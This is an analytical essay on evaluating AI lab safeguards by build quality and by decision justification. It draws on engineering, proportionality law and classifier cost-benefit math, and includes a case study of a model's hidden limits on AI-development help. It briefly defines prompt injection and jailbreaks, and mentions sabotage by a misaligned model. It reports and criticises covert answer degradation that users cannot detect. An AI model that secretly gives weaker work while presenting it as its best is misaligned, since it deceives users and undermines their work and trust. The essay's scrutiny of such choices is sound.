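# How a Measure Was Built and Whether It Should Exist: Two Questions for Evaluating AI Lab Choices

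## The two questions and the documents that answer them

Companies that develop advanced AI models explain what they do in reports on each new model, standing safety policies, risk assessments, and announcements of new restrictions. A reader can ask two questions about any measure these documents describe, and they need separate answers: did the company build it well, and should the company have adopted it at all?

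The gap is familiar from ordinary products. An engineer could have graded every part of the Juicero Press without learning that hardly anyone needed one. The press was a Wi-Fi-connected juicer that pressed packets of chopped fruit and vegetables, which its San Francisco maker sold by subscription. The Week's *4 ways the Juicero went so terribly wrong* reports that it went on sale at $699, later cut to $399, and that the venture capitalist Ben Einstein took one apart and found an "incredibly complicated piece of engineering". In April 2017 reports spread that people could squeeze the packets just as well by hand. *You Can Now Squeeze a Refund Out of Juicero’s Bag-Pressing Machine* (Lui, 2017) reported that the company offered refunds a day later. The company closed before the end of the year.

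A *measure* is anything an AI lab chooses to do and then explains in its documents, such as a safeguard, a release, a refusal to release, or a rule about who gets access. *Implementation quality* is how well the measure does what its designers meant it to do. For a classifier, a program that screens requests to a model and blocks or reroutes some of them, it depends on how many harmful requests the classifier misses, how many harmless ones it stops, and how hard it is for an attacker to get around. *Decision justification* means the reasons for adopting the measure rather than the alternatives, which always include doing nothing. These reasons concern the measure's aim, the need for it, its expected effect, the alternatives, the drawbacks and who bears them, the authority to decide, and what would reverse the decision.

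### Verification and validation

Software engineers have made a similar distinction since at least 1984, when Barry Boehm published an article on checking software requirements and designs. In the formal definitions, reproduced in course slides from UC Irvine, *verification* means determining whether the products of one phase of development fulfil the requirements set in the previous phase, and *validation* means evaluating the software at the end of development against its requirements. In Boehm's informal version, which became the popular one, verification is "Am I building the product right?" and validation is "Am I building the right product?" *From Natural Language Requirements to Graphical User Interfaces* (2026) still uses this wording. It classes acceptance testing, in which users confirm that a system meets their actual needs, as validation, and lower-level tests against a specification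 as verification.

NASA uses the same two questions. Its *Distinctions between Product Verification and Product Validation* defines verification as proof that a product complies with every "shall" statement in its requirements, and validation as proof that the product does its intended job in its intended environment and so "meets the expectations of the customer and other stakeholders". NASA also advises engineers to keep asking whether they are building the right product, especially in the earliest phases, when changing direction still costs little.

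Verification might have confirmed that the Juicero press squeezed a packet with the specified force, but validating it with a trial in a few ordinary kitchens would probably have shown that buyers could do without it. Boehm's second question is therefore a precursor of decision justification, though it is narrower in whose needs count. NASA says engineers perform validation for the benefit of customers and users. In *Verification and Validation Issues in Systems of Systems* (2013), the standard for validation is the mission need as the stakeholders perceive it.

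An AI model that finds and exploits software flaws for anyone who asks could easily pass such a test, because its customers would get what they wanted. Some of them would use it to break into other people's computers. Under NASA's wording, the public could also count as a stakeholder, but the engineer would then have to weigh the interests of people who want opposite things. That is a different job from checking whether a product meets its users' expectations. Some newer methods for assessing AI include this weighing. The scoring guide in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) has assessors identify who benefits from a system and who is harmed, and then judge whether the positive impacts outweigh the negative ones.

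### Good and bad decisions, good and bad builds

The decision to adopt a measure and the way it is built can each be good or bad, which gives four combinations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model, contains examples of two of them. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with extra classifiers, and gave Mythos 5, with some of those restrictions lifted, to a small number of vetted partners.

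Protection against *prompt injection* may well be a measure that was both worth adopting and well built. In this kind of attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or file so that a model reading it will obey them. Hardly anyone thinks a lab should leave its users open to that, and Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had achieved the best result so far on an outside benchmark from the security company Gray Swan.

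The biology and cybersecurity classifiers on Fable 5 look more like a good decision with a weaker implementation, at least if Anthropic is right that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. That risk would be a sound reason for some restriction. But Anthropic also wrote that it had put robustness and coverage first "in order to launch Fable more quickly", and would work on precision afterwards. Low precision means that the classifiers block more harmless requests. The two questions can overlap here, because the false alarm rate is a matter of implementation quality that also depends on a decision to accept more false alarms for an earlier launch, and that decision needs its own reasons.

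Suppose a classifier recognises questions about measles symptoms almost without error and refuses them all. This is a bad decision with a good build, because the classifier reliably withholds useful information from parents without hindering any attacker. If the same classifier failed to recognise questions in Spanish, it would be a bad decision with a bad build, but it would do less harm because some parents would get their answer. Fixing that fault would improve the build and make the measure more harmful.

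The outcome of a decision doesn't settle whether the decision was good, because outcomes depend partly on chance. Suppose a lab makes fifty release decisions, each with an independent 2% chance of a serious incident, and each well worth that risk on the information available. The probability of at least one incident is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. If exactly one release goes wrong, the decision behind it was no worse than the other forty-nine. Similarly, a company that releases an untested model and sees no harm may have been lucky, so the result doesn't show that it chose well.

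Many outcomes together can show whether an estimate was accurate. Ten incidents in fifty releases, for example, would be strong evidence that the 2% estimate was far too low. But to judge a single decision, a reader has to look at the reasons the lab had at the time. If labs record those reasons anywhere, it is in the documents they publish around the decision.

### Four kinds of document

A *frontier safety policy* usually comes first. It contains a lab's standing rules on which capabilities call for which protections, and the lab writes it before it knows what a particular future model can do. *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, by Buhl, Hilton and colleagues for the UK's AI Security Institute, counts more than 11 such policies. In them, developers outline the main risks and how they will measure and reduce them.

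Anthropic's document is the Responsible Scaling Policy. Its policy page lists eight versions between September 2023 and May 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). The policy centers on the *capability threshold*, a level of ability at which a model requires extra protections. One threshold is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons.

The policy binds Anthropic's staff, and the company has said it hopes other companies will draw on it for their own policies. It mainly helps answer the second question in a general way, by describing when Anthropic will treat a protection as necessary. It is less useful for judging a particular release. Anthropic treats the rules as a minimum, and in version 3.1 it made explicit that it may pause development even when the policy does not require it to.

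The second kind of document, the *safeguards announcement*, is a post in which a lab describes a new technical or procedural limit. Some appear before the safeguard exists. In October 2024 Anthropic published non-binding plans for the protections it calls ASL-3, the set its policy required for models past certain thresholds. The plans had four layers:

- controls on who gets access
- classifiers that screen prompts and answers in real time
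- slower and more thorough monitoring after the fact
- rapid repair once someone finds a *jailbreak*, a way of getting past the safeguards

The document was intended for organisations working on similar systems. It briefly states the purpose, which was to prevent misuse that could enable severe harm, but nearly all of it is about design.

Other announcements come out on launch day and address customers. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 along with Providing Mythos 5* reported that in the Fable 5 announcement, Anthropic argued that without safeguards, people could misuse the model's abilities in areas such as cybersecurity to do serious harm. In the system card, Anthropic refers readers to that launch post for the specific reasoning behind the cybersecurity, biology and chemistry classifiers. An announcement may therefore address either question, depending on what the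 lab wants to explain.

A *system card* is the report that a lab publishes with a model on its capabilities, tests, risks and safeguards. It descends from the model card, a much shorter document. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that developers attach a record of one or two pages to every trained model. The team, mostly from Google, presented the paper at a conference in January 2019. Researchers had found that commercial face-analysis systems made more errors on darker-skinned women, and people choosing a model had no standard way to learn of such faults before using it.

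A *model card* would give the model's intended uses, the uses to avoid, and its measured performance for different groups of people. Mitchell and colleagues supplied two sample cards, one for a model that detects smiles and one for a model that detects toxic comments. The card was meant mainly to help adopters decide whether to use the model. None of the nine suggested sections is about whether the developer should release it.

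In February 2022, Meta proposed documenting whole systems as well as single models, because a product such as a social media feed may combine many models. *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning* (Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues, 2022) proposed cards that would show a system's components, how they interact and how they use data. Meta presented the cards to the public in *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) as a resource for everyday users, and an early example explained how Instagram ranks its feed.

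In March 2023 OpenAI used the name "system card" for a document more concerned with danger. *GPT-4 System Card* credits both earlier forms in a footnote and reports on weapons, cybersecurity, disinformation and other hazards that more than 50 experts helped investigate. It was 60 pages long, according to a post titled *GPT-4* on the forum LessWrong. By June 2026 the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 ran to 319 pages, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz.

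Much of that bulk is measurement. Anthropic's assessment of whether the model behaves as intended runs from page 98 to page 216, and another 56 pages report capabilities. The introduction to Fable 5's new safeguards runs from page 13 to page 14. Page counts are a crude guide, since a good reason can be short, but they fit the purpose of these documents, which is mainly to report how a model performs and how well its protections work. OpenAI said openly that its GPT-4 card concentrated on safety challenges "not because they necessarily outweigh the potential benefits", but to encourage further safety work. A document with that purpose is not meant to weigh the whole case for release.

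Still, many readers now expect some of that case. *System Cards and the Public Form of AI Accountability* (Samadi, 2026) includes the reasoning behind deployment in its definition of a system card, and names policymakers, safety researchers, journalists and business customers among the card's readers. No agreed format settles whether that reasoning belongs there. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) notes that Microsoft publishes "transparency notes" and Google publishes model cards, which serve much the same purpose.

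A *risk report* assesses all of Anthropic's current models together. Anthropic made these reports part of its policy with version 3.0, in February 2026. Each report estimates the overall risk based on what the models can do, how people might misuse them or the models might misbehave, and what protections are in place. The reports come out periodically, not necessarily with every new model. Between reports, Anthropic uses system cards to explain how a new model changes the latest assessment. The policy requires this analysis if the new model is significantly more capable than every model whose risks Anthropic has already analysed in public.

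The readers of risk reports include the general public and people with some power over the company. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees Anthropic, has been able to request an outside review of the reports. Of the four kinds of document, risk reports bear most directly on whether a lab should go ahead, because a high overall risk would be a strong reason to stop.

In a *safety case*, a developer argues step by step from the evidence to the conclusion that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. The argument includes a precise claim about what "safe" means. Buhl and colleagues recommend that labs use safety cases to test particular systems against the general rules in a safety policy.

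## Why a well-built measure can still be the wrong decision

A system can pass every check its auditors set and still be one that nobody should build. *A Mulching Proposal* (Keyes, Hutson and Durbin, 2019) makes this argument through a satirical audit of an invented company, Logan-Nolan Industries, which grinds elderly people into a nutritious slurry and sells it as food. Volunteers have run short, so the company has automated its search for more. An algorithm combs social media and communications data for people with few social ties, a computer vision system picks out those who look older than 60, and drones fetch them.

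Writing as helpful consultants, Keyes and colleagues assess the system for fairness, accountability and transparency, standards that researchers often apply to algorithms. To assess fairness, they compare how often it selects people of different races and genders. At first it selects 44.6% of white cisgender men, 11.2% of African-American cisgender women and 0.8% of Native American transgender women. After the company adds data on 3,000 more people, every group's rate is between 41.2% and 56.9%. The consultants count this as a success. But the rate has stayed the same for one group and risen for all the others, so the fairer system would kill many more people.

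The system also passes the other two checks. A person a drone selects has ten seconds to object, and a human operator can then reverse the decision. The drone also lists the variables behind the choice and the person's score on each. Relatives have 30 days to appeal, and if the selection was wrong, the company will supply another elderly person at a discount.

Near the end of their paper, Keyes and colleagues themselves raise the obvious complaint that work like theirs treats an algorithm's failures as "a question of implementation" and ignores whether killing old people is wrong.

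One invented case is enough to show that a monstrous system could pass, though it can't show how often real audits have this blind spot. A defender of the three standards could reply that the consultants applied them badly. The paper defines an accountable system as one that answers to the people subject to it, and a company that really answered to the people on its list would have closed at once. That reading of "accountable" seems right to me, but a defender who relies on it has accepted the main point, which is that a standard strong enough to stop the mulching would have to let people challenge the whole program as well as their own classification.

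*Slurry-as-a-Service* (2026) updates the joke for language models by satirizing pluralistic alignment, the effort to make models serve people with differing values. The fictional product adapts to the values of whichever society uses it, so one society might mulch the elderly while another mulches women or immigrants. Consulting more people about whom to select doesn't help much if they can't choose to mulch no one.

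COMPAS, a tool American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend, has attracted the same narrow kind of scrutiny. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that its false positive rate was nearly twice as high for Black defendants as for white ones, and most of the argument that followed was about this disparity. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, asks readers to imagine that ProPublica had found no disparity. Courts would still be detaining people for what they might do, and people have long disagreed about whether that is just. Narayanan doesn't try to settle that debate, but points out that comparing error rates can't settle it.

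Narayanan also looks at hiring software, which vendors advertise as having passed bias audits. As far as Narayanan knows, no vendor has let independent auditors check whether its software predicts job performance. When outsiders tested one tool that scores video interviews, it scored the same video much higher after they digitally added a bookshelf to the background.

### Seven questions about a decision

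Courts have a more systematic way of asking whether a measure should exist. When a government restricts certain rights, judges in many countries apply a test of *proportionality*, which developed in German administrative law and later spread to the European courts. Reed (2026), in *What judges talk about when they talk about proportionality*, explains the version that UK courts use, which they took from Canada. It has four parts, often called legitimate aim, suitability, necessity and balance:

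1. Is the objective important enough to justify limiting a right?
2. Is there a rational connection between the measure and the objective?
3. Could the government have used a less intrusive measure without giving up too much of the objective?
4. Does the harm to the people affected outweigh the good that the measure is likely to do?

The leading UK case is the Supreme Court's *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury (No 2)* (2013). It concerned an October 2009 order that barred UK financial firms from dealing with a large Iranian bank because of the bank's alleged connection with Iran's nuclear programme. The order shut the bank out of the UK financial sector, as the Treasury intended, and the bank put its lost revenue at about $25 million a year. Five of the nine justices nevertheless found the order disproportionate, largely because the Treasury had no good reason for singling out this bank from other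 Iranian banks.

Four of the seven questions about a lab's decision come directly from this test: the measure's aim, its expected effect, the alternatives, and the harm it does and to whom. The question about harm has to be asked separately. Reed cites the Canadian judge Beverley McLachlin, who noted that the first three parts of the test all concern the law's purpose, and only the balancing stage takes full account of the harm to individuals. A measure could have an excellent aim, achieve it, and be the mildest one available, yet still do people too much harm.

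The remaining three questions come from the rules around the test. One is whether the measure is needed. Before the Treasury could restrict Bank Mellat, it had to believe on reasonable grounds that weapons development in Iran posed a significant risk to the UK. An important aim doesn't establish that there is a problem to solve. Preventing biological attacks is important, for example, but restricting a model's answers does little to prevent them if attackers can get the same answers elsewhere. The need for a restriction therefore depends on the model's *marginal risk*, the risk it adds beyond what other models and tools would create anyway.

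A measure can also fail for lack of authority. UK courts ask whether a measure is lawful before they ask whether it is proportionate. Reed describes an extradition case that the government lost at this stage because it had unlawfully failed to bring into force protections that Parliament had enacted. But Barak (2012) writes in *Proper purpose* that "Legality does not equal legitimacy", and a limit on a constitutional right needs a justification as well as legal authority.

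The last question is what would reverse the decision. The order against Bank Mellat expired automatically after a year. The UK Supreme Court's *Shvidler v Secretary of State for Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Affairs* (2025) explains that a minister must lift a sanction on an individual if the conditions for imposing it no longer hold. The sanctioned person can ask for this at any time. Ministers also had to review each asset freeze every three years until Parliament repealed that duty in 2022.

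Test results can answer some of these questions much better than others.

| Question | What a reader would ask about a safeguard | What test results can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | What harm does the lab want to prevent, and does it matter enough? | Nothing |
| Need | Would the harm happen without the safeguard? | Part of the answer, from tests of what the model can do compared with other tools |
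| Expected effect | How much of the harm will the safeguard prevent? | A good estimate of what it catches, but little on whether attackers go elsewhere |
| Alternatives | Would a milder safeguard, or none, be better? | Part of the answer, if the lab has tested the alternatives too |
| Costs and who bears them | What do people lose, and which people? | The number of wrong refusals, but not how much each one matters |
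| Authority | Who is entitled to decide? | Nothing |
| Reversal | What would make the lab change its mind? | Whether a condition for reversal holds, once the lab has chosen one |

The legal model fits AI labs imperfectly. Proportionality protects people's rights against the state, and getting an answer from a chatbot is not a human right. The law in some regulated industries requires companies to assess alternatives, but private firms generally have more freedom than governments to make bad decisions. The questions are still reasonable to ask a company whose choices affect millions of people, and it could answer them in a few lines when little is at stake. Readers of a lab's documents might also give it more latitude if it answers them. Reed notes that the European Court of Human Rights does this for states when it can see that they considered proportionality carefully.

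### The option of not building

Designers can easily skip asking whether something is needed, because their job is to design things. *When the Implication Is Not to Design (Technology)*, a short 2011 conference paper by Baumer and Silberman, offers three questions for deciding whether a technology is appropriate. Could a low-tech or non-technological approach work equally well? Might the technology do more harm than the situation it is meant to improve? Does it solve the real problem, or only a version of the problem that a computer can handle?

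Their examples are mostly modest. One proposal was to put temperature sensors in a garden to find the warm spots for tomatoes, but gardeners have found these spots without sensors for centuries, and a newcomer could ask the neighbours. Another was a handheld device for taking notes in church, which worshippers thought might disturb their "inner stillness". A carbon calculator can show that a hybrid car emits less than an ordinary one, but it does little to make the user consider a bicycle.

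AI safeguards are a particularly good case for asking whether solving the computable version of a problem helps with the real one. A lab can measure how many dangerous prompts in a test set a classifier blocks. But the lab wants to stop people from building weapons, and a determined attacker may split a project into harmless-looking prompts or use another company's model. A high score is some evidence of progress on the real problem, though how much depends on what attackers would do once blocked.

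Baumer and Silberman tell their colleagues to keep building technology, but they want researchers to value a finding that something shouldn't be built as much as a finding about how to build it. They also suggest publishing abandoned alternatives along with the reasons for dropping them. It would be useful for AI labs to do this in their documents too, since a reader who sees only the chosen safeguard can't tell whether the lab considered a milder one.

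In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) go further and argue that a whole category of systems should be considered illegitimate until their developers show otherwise. They define *predictive optimization* as using machine learning to predict something about a person's future and then making a decision about that person based on the prediction. COMPAS is one example, and other systems predict which job applicants will perform well or which children are at risk of maltreatment.

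Wang and colleagues reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, chose eight consequential systems, and checked each against seven objections. Some objections are about accuracy, such as the difficulty of predicting social outcomes. Others are about the step from prediction to action. A court may predict correctly that a defendant will miss a hearing but still not know whether to detain the defendant or help them get to court. Its action may even make matters worse, since higher bail can increase the likelihood of reoffending.

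They found at least partial evidence for all 56 combinations of system and objection. This is less damning than it sounds, because they counted both their own analysis and evidence from closely related systems as partial evidence. They also chose the eight systems for their importance, so the sample isn't random. The result is a good reason to ask developers hard questions, but weaker support for a presumption against every system of this kind.

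The presumption would shift the burden of proof. Wang and colleagues write that civil society now has to show that these systems are harmful, and they want developers to have to show that the systems are not. They also question the developer's authority, because a public agency that buys such a tool is in effect letting the developer make policy. They allow exceptions. Predicting who might want a holiday, in order to send them travel deals, needs little justification because little is at stake. A flawed system may also be legitimate if every alternative, including shutting it down, has the same flaws or causes other serious harms.

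The burden of proof is harder to assign when an AI lab chooses between releasing a model freely and restricting it. If the lab must justify every restriction, free release becomes the default, and the public bears the risk when the evidence is unclear. If it must justify every release, users live with restrictions they may not need. Either rule favours one side before anyone has looked at the case, so a lab that relies on one should explain why it chose it.

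### A worked example

A simple calculation shows how much of a decision can lie outside the test results. Suppose a safeguard screens N requests, and a share p of them is harmful. It catches a share r of the harmful requests and wrongly flags a share f of the rest. Each catch averts harm worth H on average, and each wrong flag costs C. The catches are then worth NprH in total, and the wrong flags cost N(1 − p)fC, so compared with doing nothing:

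Net value = N[prH − (1 − p)fC]

The safeguard beats doing nothing if H is greater than (1 − p)fC / (pr).

Suppose a strict safeguard catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the others, and each wrong flag costs $1. If 10 out of a million requests are harmful, the safeguard catches 9.5 of them on average and costs everyone else about $10,000. It is worth having only if each catch prevents more than about $1,053 of harm. If 1,000 of the million requests are harmful, it catches 950 of them on average for about the same cost, and the threshold drops to about $10.52 per catch.

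Beating nothing isn't enough if something else would be better still. Suppose the lab could use a milder safeguard that catches only 80% of harmful requests but wrongly flags just 0.1% of the others. With 10 harmful requests in a million, the strict safeguard makes 1.5 more catches on average and about 9,000 more wrong flags, so it is the better of the two only if H exceeds about $6,000. Given these three options, the best choice depends on H as follows:

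| Harmful requests per million | Do nothing | Milder safeguard | Strict safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | H below $125 | H from $125 to $6,000 | H above $6,000 |
| 1,000 | H below $1.25 | H from $1.25 to $60 | H above $60 |

If H is $2,000, the strict safeguard is the wrong choice in the first row and the right one in the second, although r and f are the same in both. Because r and f describe how the safeguard was built, the values of p, H and C and the list of alternatives have to come from other sources.

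H is especially hard to estimate, because most of the requests a safeguard catches would have caused no harm. If one in a million of them would have led to a disaster costing $10 billion, H is $10,000, and with 10 harmful requests in a million, the strict safeguard is the best of the three options. If the chance is one in 100 million, H is $100 and the lab should do nothing. I doubt anyone can tell those two probabilities apart with much confidence.

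The usual summary statistics can hide this. With 10 harmful requests in a million, the strict safeguard classifies about 99% of requests correctly, but a program that never flagged anything would be right 99.999% of the time. Weather forecasters had the same problem in the 1880s, when John Finley's results indicated that more than 95% of his tornado forecasts were correct. Critics soon showed that the percentage of correct forecasts was the wrong measure for such rare events, as Murphy recounts in a history of the affair.

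Precision, the share of flags that are correct, can mislead too. On a test set where half the prompts are harmful, 99% of the strict safeguard's flags will be correct. In use, where 10 requests in a million are harmful, only about one flag in 1,050 will be correct.

In *The numerical measure of the success of predictions* (1884), the philosopher Charles Peirce proposed a better method, which counts a profit for each correct alarm and subtracts a loss for each false one. Medical researchers have used a version of this since 2006 to decide whether a diagnostic test is worth using. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* gives their formula for "net benefit", which is the formula above divided by N and H. *Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (2022) recommends comparing any such test with two crude policies, treating everyone and treating no one. Treating everyone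 corresponds to blocking every request, which would be better than the strict safeguard only if H exceeded about $2 million.

The method's obvious weakness is that it relies on the profit and the loss, which *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* notes are unknown in most applications. But a decision-maker often doesn't need exact values. A lab choosing between the two safeguards at the lower p only has to judge whether H is above or below $6,000, and if its best guess is $50,000, even a large error wouldn't change the answer. The $6,000 threshold also helps with the question of reversal, because it shows how far an estimate would have to move before the lab should switch.

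The formula also leaves out authority and how costs are distributed. It adds up everyone's costs, so a thousand people losing a dollar each count the same as one patient losing $1,000 because a classifier blocked an urgent medical question.

### How far the two questions come apart

The build and the decision are less separate than the example suggests, because whether a lab should adopt a measure depends partly on how well it can build it. Suppose H is $500, 10 requests in a million are harmful, and the strict safeguard is the only one available. The lab shouldn't use it, because the break-even value of H is $1,053. If engineers cut the wrong flags from 1% to 0.1% without losing any catches, the break-even value falls to $105 and the safeguard becomes worth using. Wang and colleagues rely on the same connection. They argue that predictive optimization "fails on its own terms", meaning that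 it doesn't deliver the accuracy, fairness and efficiency its developers promise, and conclude from this that it lacks legitimacy.

In turn, r and f depend on someone's view of how bad each kind of error is, even though they look like pure engineering results. A classifier typically gives each request a score, and the lab chooses the score at which to block. A lower cutoff raises both r and f. The best cutoff depends on the stakes. The lab should block a request when the probability that it is harmful exceeds C / (C + H), which is about one in 2,000 if H is $2,000 and C is $1. *Decision curve analysis* describes a similar threshold in medicine, which determines both which patients count as positive and how much weight a false positive gets.

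Changing a measure's design can also change what the lab is deciding. Hiding from users that a safeguard has acted, as with the limits on AI-development help in Claude Fable 5, raises a question of honesty that an open refusal doesn't. Similarly, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that each fix they suggest for predictive optimization, such as replacing a complex model with a simple one that people can contest, moves the system slightly away from the category they are criticising.

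Judges have met this problem when applying the proportionality test. In *Bank Mellat*, Lord Sumption called the parts of the test "logically separate" but said they always overlap in practice, since a single fact can bear on several of them. The UK Supreme Court quoted this with the rest of the test in *Shvidler*. A classifier's false alarm rate similarly bears on more than one question, because it measures how well the classifier works and false alarms are also a drawback of having one.

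The two questions are different, although they rely on some of the same facts. Poor engineering can ruin a good idea, but building a measure well can't make up for a bad aim. In the formula, a perfect safeguard (r = 1 and f = 0) has a net value of NpH, which is positive only if H is. For the mulching machine, H is negative because every "catch" is a death, so every improvement in r makes things worse. The same is true of the classifier that withholds information about measles from parents.

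Most of a lab's measures have a defensible aim but are built imperfectly, and for these a reader needs to know both how the measure was built and why the lab decided to use it. Someone who knows only that a classifier catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the rest can't tell whether it is better than a milder one or none at all. They would also need at least the lab's rough estimates of p, H and C, the alternatives it considered, and its reason for choosing the classifier's cutoff.

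## The hidden limits on AI-development help in Claude Fable 5

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it disclosed in the system card that the model would deliberately give some users weaker help without telling them. The limit covered requests aimed at "frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced large language models. Anthropic's examples were designing the chips and building both the pipelines for a model's first stage of training and the systems that spread training across many machines.

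Fable 5's other new restrictions were visible to users. When a classifier flagged a request about cybersecurity or biology in one of Anthropic's apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead and the user saw a notice. Under the AI-development limit, Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would alter the request or the model's internal processing, without telling the user, to make the answer less useful. The programmer Simon Willison quoted the passage at length the next day in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (2026). He believed it was the first time Anthropic had announced silent interventions of this kind.

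Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. That is narrow, but those organisations might have run into it often. If each sent an average amount of traffic, roughly 30% or more of their requests would have received weaker answers. The true share was probably lower, because organisations that train large models probably send far more traffic than average.

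The 0.03% estimate, or about 300 requests in a million, also doesn't show how accurately the limit picked out its targets. In a million requests, Anthropic's system might have caught 250 out of 1,000 genuine frontier-development requests along with 50 harmless ones, or all 30 genuine requests along with 270 harmless ones. There can't have been more than about 300 false alarms per million requests, though.

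### The reversal

*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that a backlash among AI researchers, developers and policy experts began within hours. On 10 June, Anthropic told journalists that it would make the limit visible. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson said, and apologised. The company published a revised system card on 11 June. Under the new design, Anthropic's apps pass a flagged request to Opus 4.8 and tell the user. Programmers who connect their own software to Claude get a refusal by default, with a reason.

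*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a post for developers in which Anthropic explained the original choice. According to the post, users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden safeguard can be narrower, which let Anthropic launch quickly "with very few false positives".

This is plausible as engineering. The spokesperson who apologised also warned that users might now see more false positives while Anthropic refined its classifiers. So Anthropic accepted a less precise safeguard to get one it could defend in public. The decision behind the limit improved, even though the limit itself probably got worse on one measure of implementation quality.

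The explanation came a day late, though. In the passage Willison quoted, Anthropic said the limit would be invisible and described how it would work, but gave no reason for hiding it.

### What changed in the stated reasons

The limit appears in Section 1.5 of the card, on new safeguards. The two versions differ in more than the design.

| | Passage of 9 June | Revised passage of 11 June |
|---|---|---|
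| Flagged requests | Fable 5 gives a weaker answer and the user doesn't know | Opus 4.8 answers and the user knows, or the user gets a refusal with a reason |
| Main concern | Recent models can accelerate their own development | Claude could speed up AI development overall, including at companies with weaker safeguards |
| Terms of service | They already forbid using Claude to develop competing models | The same |
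| Stated uncertainty | None | Anthropic is unsure how severe the risks are |
| Expected reach | About 0.03% of traffic; most coding work unaffected | No figure; most AI development and research unaffected |

In the changelog, Anthropic describes the edit to Section 1.5 as an update to how the safeguard behaves. Judging by the passage Willison quoted, the edit also expanded the reasons given for the safeguard.

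The original argument relied heavily on the terms of service. Anthropic wrote that enforcing them through safeguards "avoids accelerating the actors most willing to violate these terms". This is a reasonable point about enforcement, because a ban that only honest developers obey gives dishonest ones an advantage. But it assumes the ban itself is justified.

In the revised passage, Anthropic says more about the harm the limit is supposed to prevent. It quotes its own earlier worry about helping other developers build powerful systems "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". The quotation comes from Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026), which offers less support than a reader might expect.

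In that report, Anthropic lists three ways it may be speeding up other developers. They might train their own models on Claude's answers, a practice called distillation. They might learn from leaks or from studying Claude. Anthropic's commercial success might also attract investment and computing power to the whole industry. The list doesn't include rivals using Claude to write their training software, although the same worry easily extends to that.

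Anthropic also wrote that it "isn't obvious" whether faster AI development increases or reduces risk overall. Faster development leaves less time to study models that are capable but not yet very dangerous and to improve safety practices, and it gives the rest of the world less time to adapt or regulate. But it may preserve democracies' lead over authoritarian governments. It may also make highly advanced AI more likely to arrive before computing hardware becomes so plentiful that progress speeds up even more, and while training methods resemble today's, which Anthropic considers relatively unlikely to produce dangerous goals.

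Someone could be unsure about acceleration in general and still not want to help careless developers. That position is coherent, but it applies only to careless developers, and Anthropic applied the limit to all developers.

*After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports another reason for the limit, which a company spokesperson gave outside the card. The spokesperson said that the US and its allies have an edge in advanced chips and the software that runs them, and that the limit keeps foreign adversaries from using Claude to erode that edge. The revised Section 1.5 doesn't include national security among its reasons.

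### Objections to the secrecy

Some of the angriest critics objected mainly to the limits being hidden. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, was appalled to have his access "rug pulled in an under the table fashion", as Goldman reported. A Reddit user quoted in Gizmodo's *Anthropic Apologizes For One of the Guardrails on Its Fable 5 Model* thought a refusal would be "fair enough", but described the hidden limit as "taking your money and poisoning your code base".

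The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepted the limit's aim but objected to its secrecy. He thought Anthropic was entitled to stop people from using its product to build competing ones, whether its motive was safety, business or both. He also understood why it had hidden the limit. But he argued that if a safeguard secretly weakens 0.03% of answers, people may suspect a far larger share, perhaps 3%. A visible limit that triggered ten times as often would disrupt users less, since at worst they would get an answer from Opus 4.8.

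His numbers are illustrations, but the problem he describes is real. A programmer who gets a bad answer from a model with a hidden limit can't tell whether the limit or an ordinary mistake caused it. They may spend days looking for a fault in their own work, even if no classifier flagged them. A false alarm rate leaves out this lost time because it counts only the people whose requests the classifier flagged.

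Mowshowitz also noted in Anthropic's defence that every AI company shapes its models' answers in ways users can't see. Training a model to avoid violent stories is one example. But that kind of training usually affects everyone who asks, and it doesn't normally give selected customers worse technical work while letting them believe it is the model's best.

The secrecy was also hard to reconcile with another part of the card. There, Anthropic considers the risk that a misaligned model might undermine research at other AI developers, and relies partly on those developers noticing "clumsy or inexplicable actions". If Fable 5 was deliberately giving some of them poor answers, they would have found real sabotage harder to recognise. Anthropic had evidently thought about some connection between the two, because the first version of the card had a footnote in that section about the alignment of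 models under the hidden limit. The company deleted the footnote when it changed the design.

### Whether to have the limit at all

Making the limits visible dealt with the Reddit user's complaint. Willison called the change good news but still wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals entirely. He objects to the decision to limit this kind of help, and the seven decision questions show how much of that decision Anthropic explained.

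Anthropic gave several aims: to avoid speeding up AI development overall, to avoid helping developers with weaker safeguards, and to protect an American and allied advantage. Each is important enough to justify some restriction, but they call for different ones. A limit meant to slow the whole field should probably start with Anthropic, which says it uses Mythos 5 extensively in its daily work. A limit aimed at weak safeguards should exempt developers with strong ones. If the target is foreign adversaries, there is little reason to restrict an American university laboratory.

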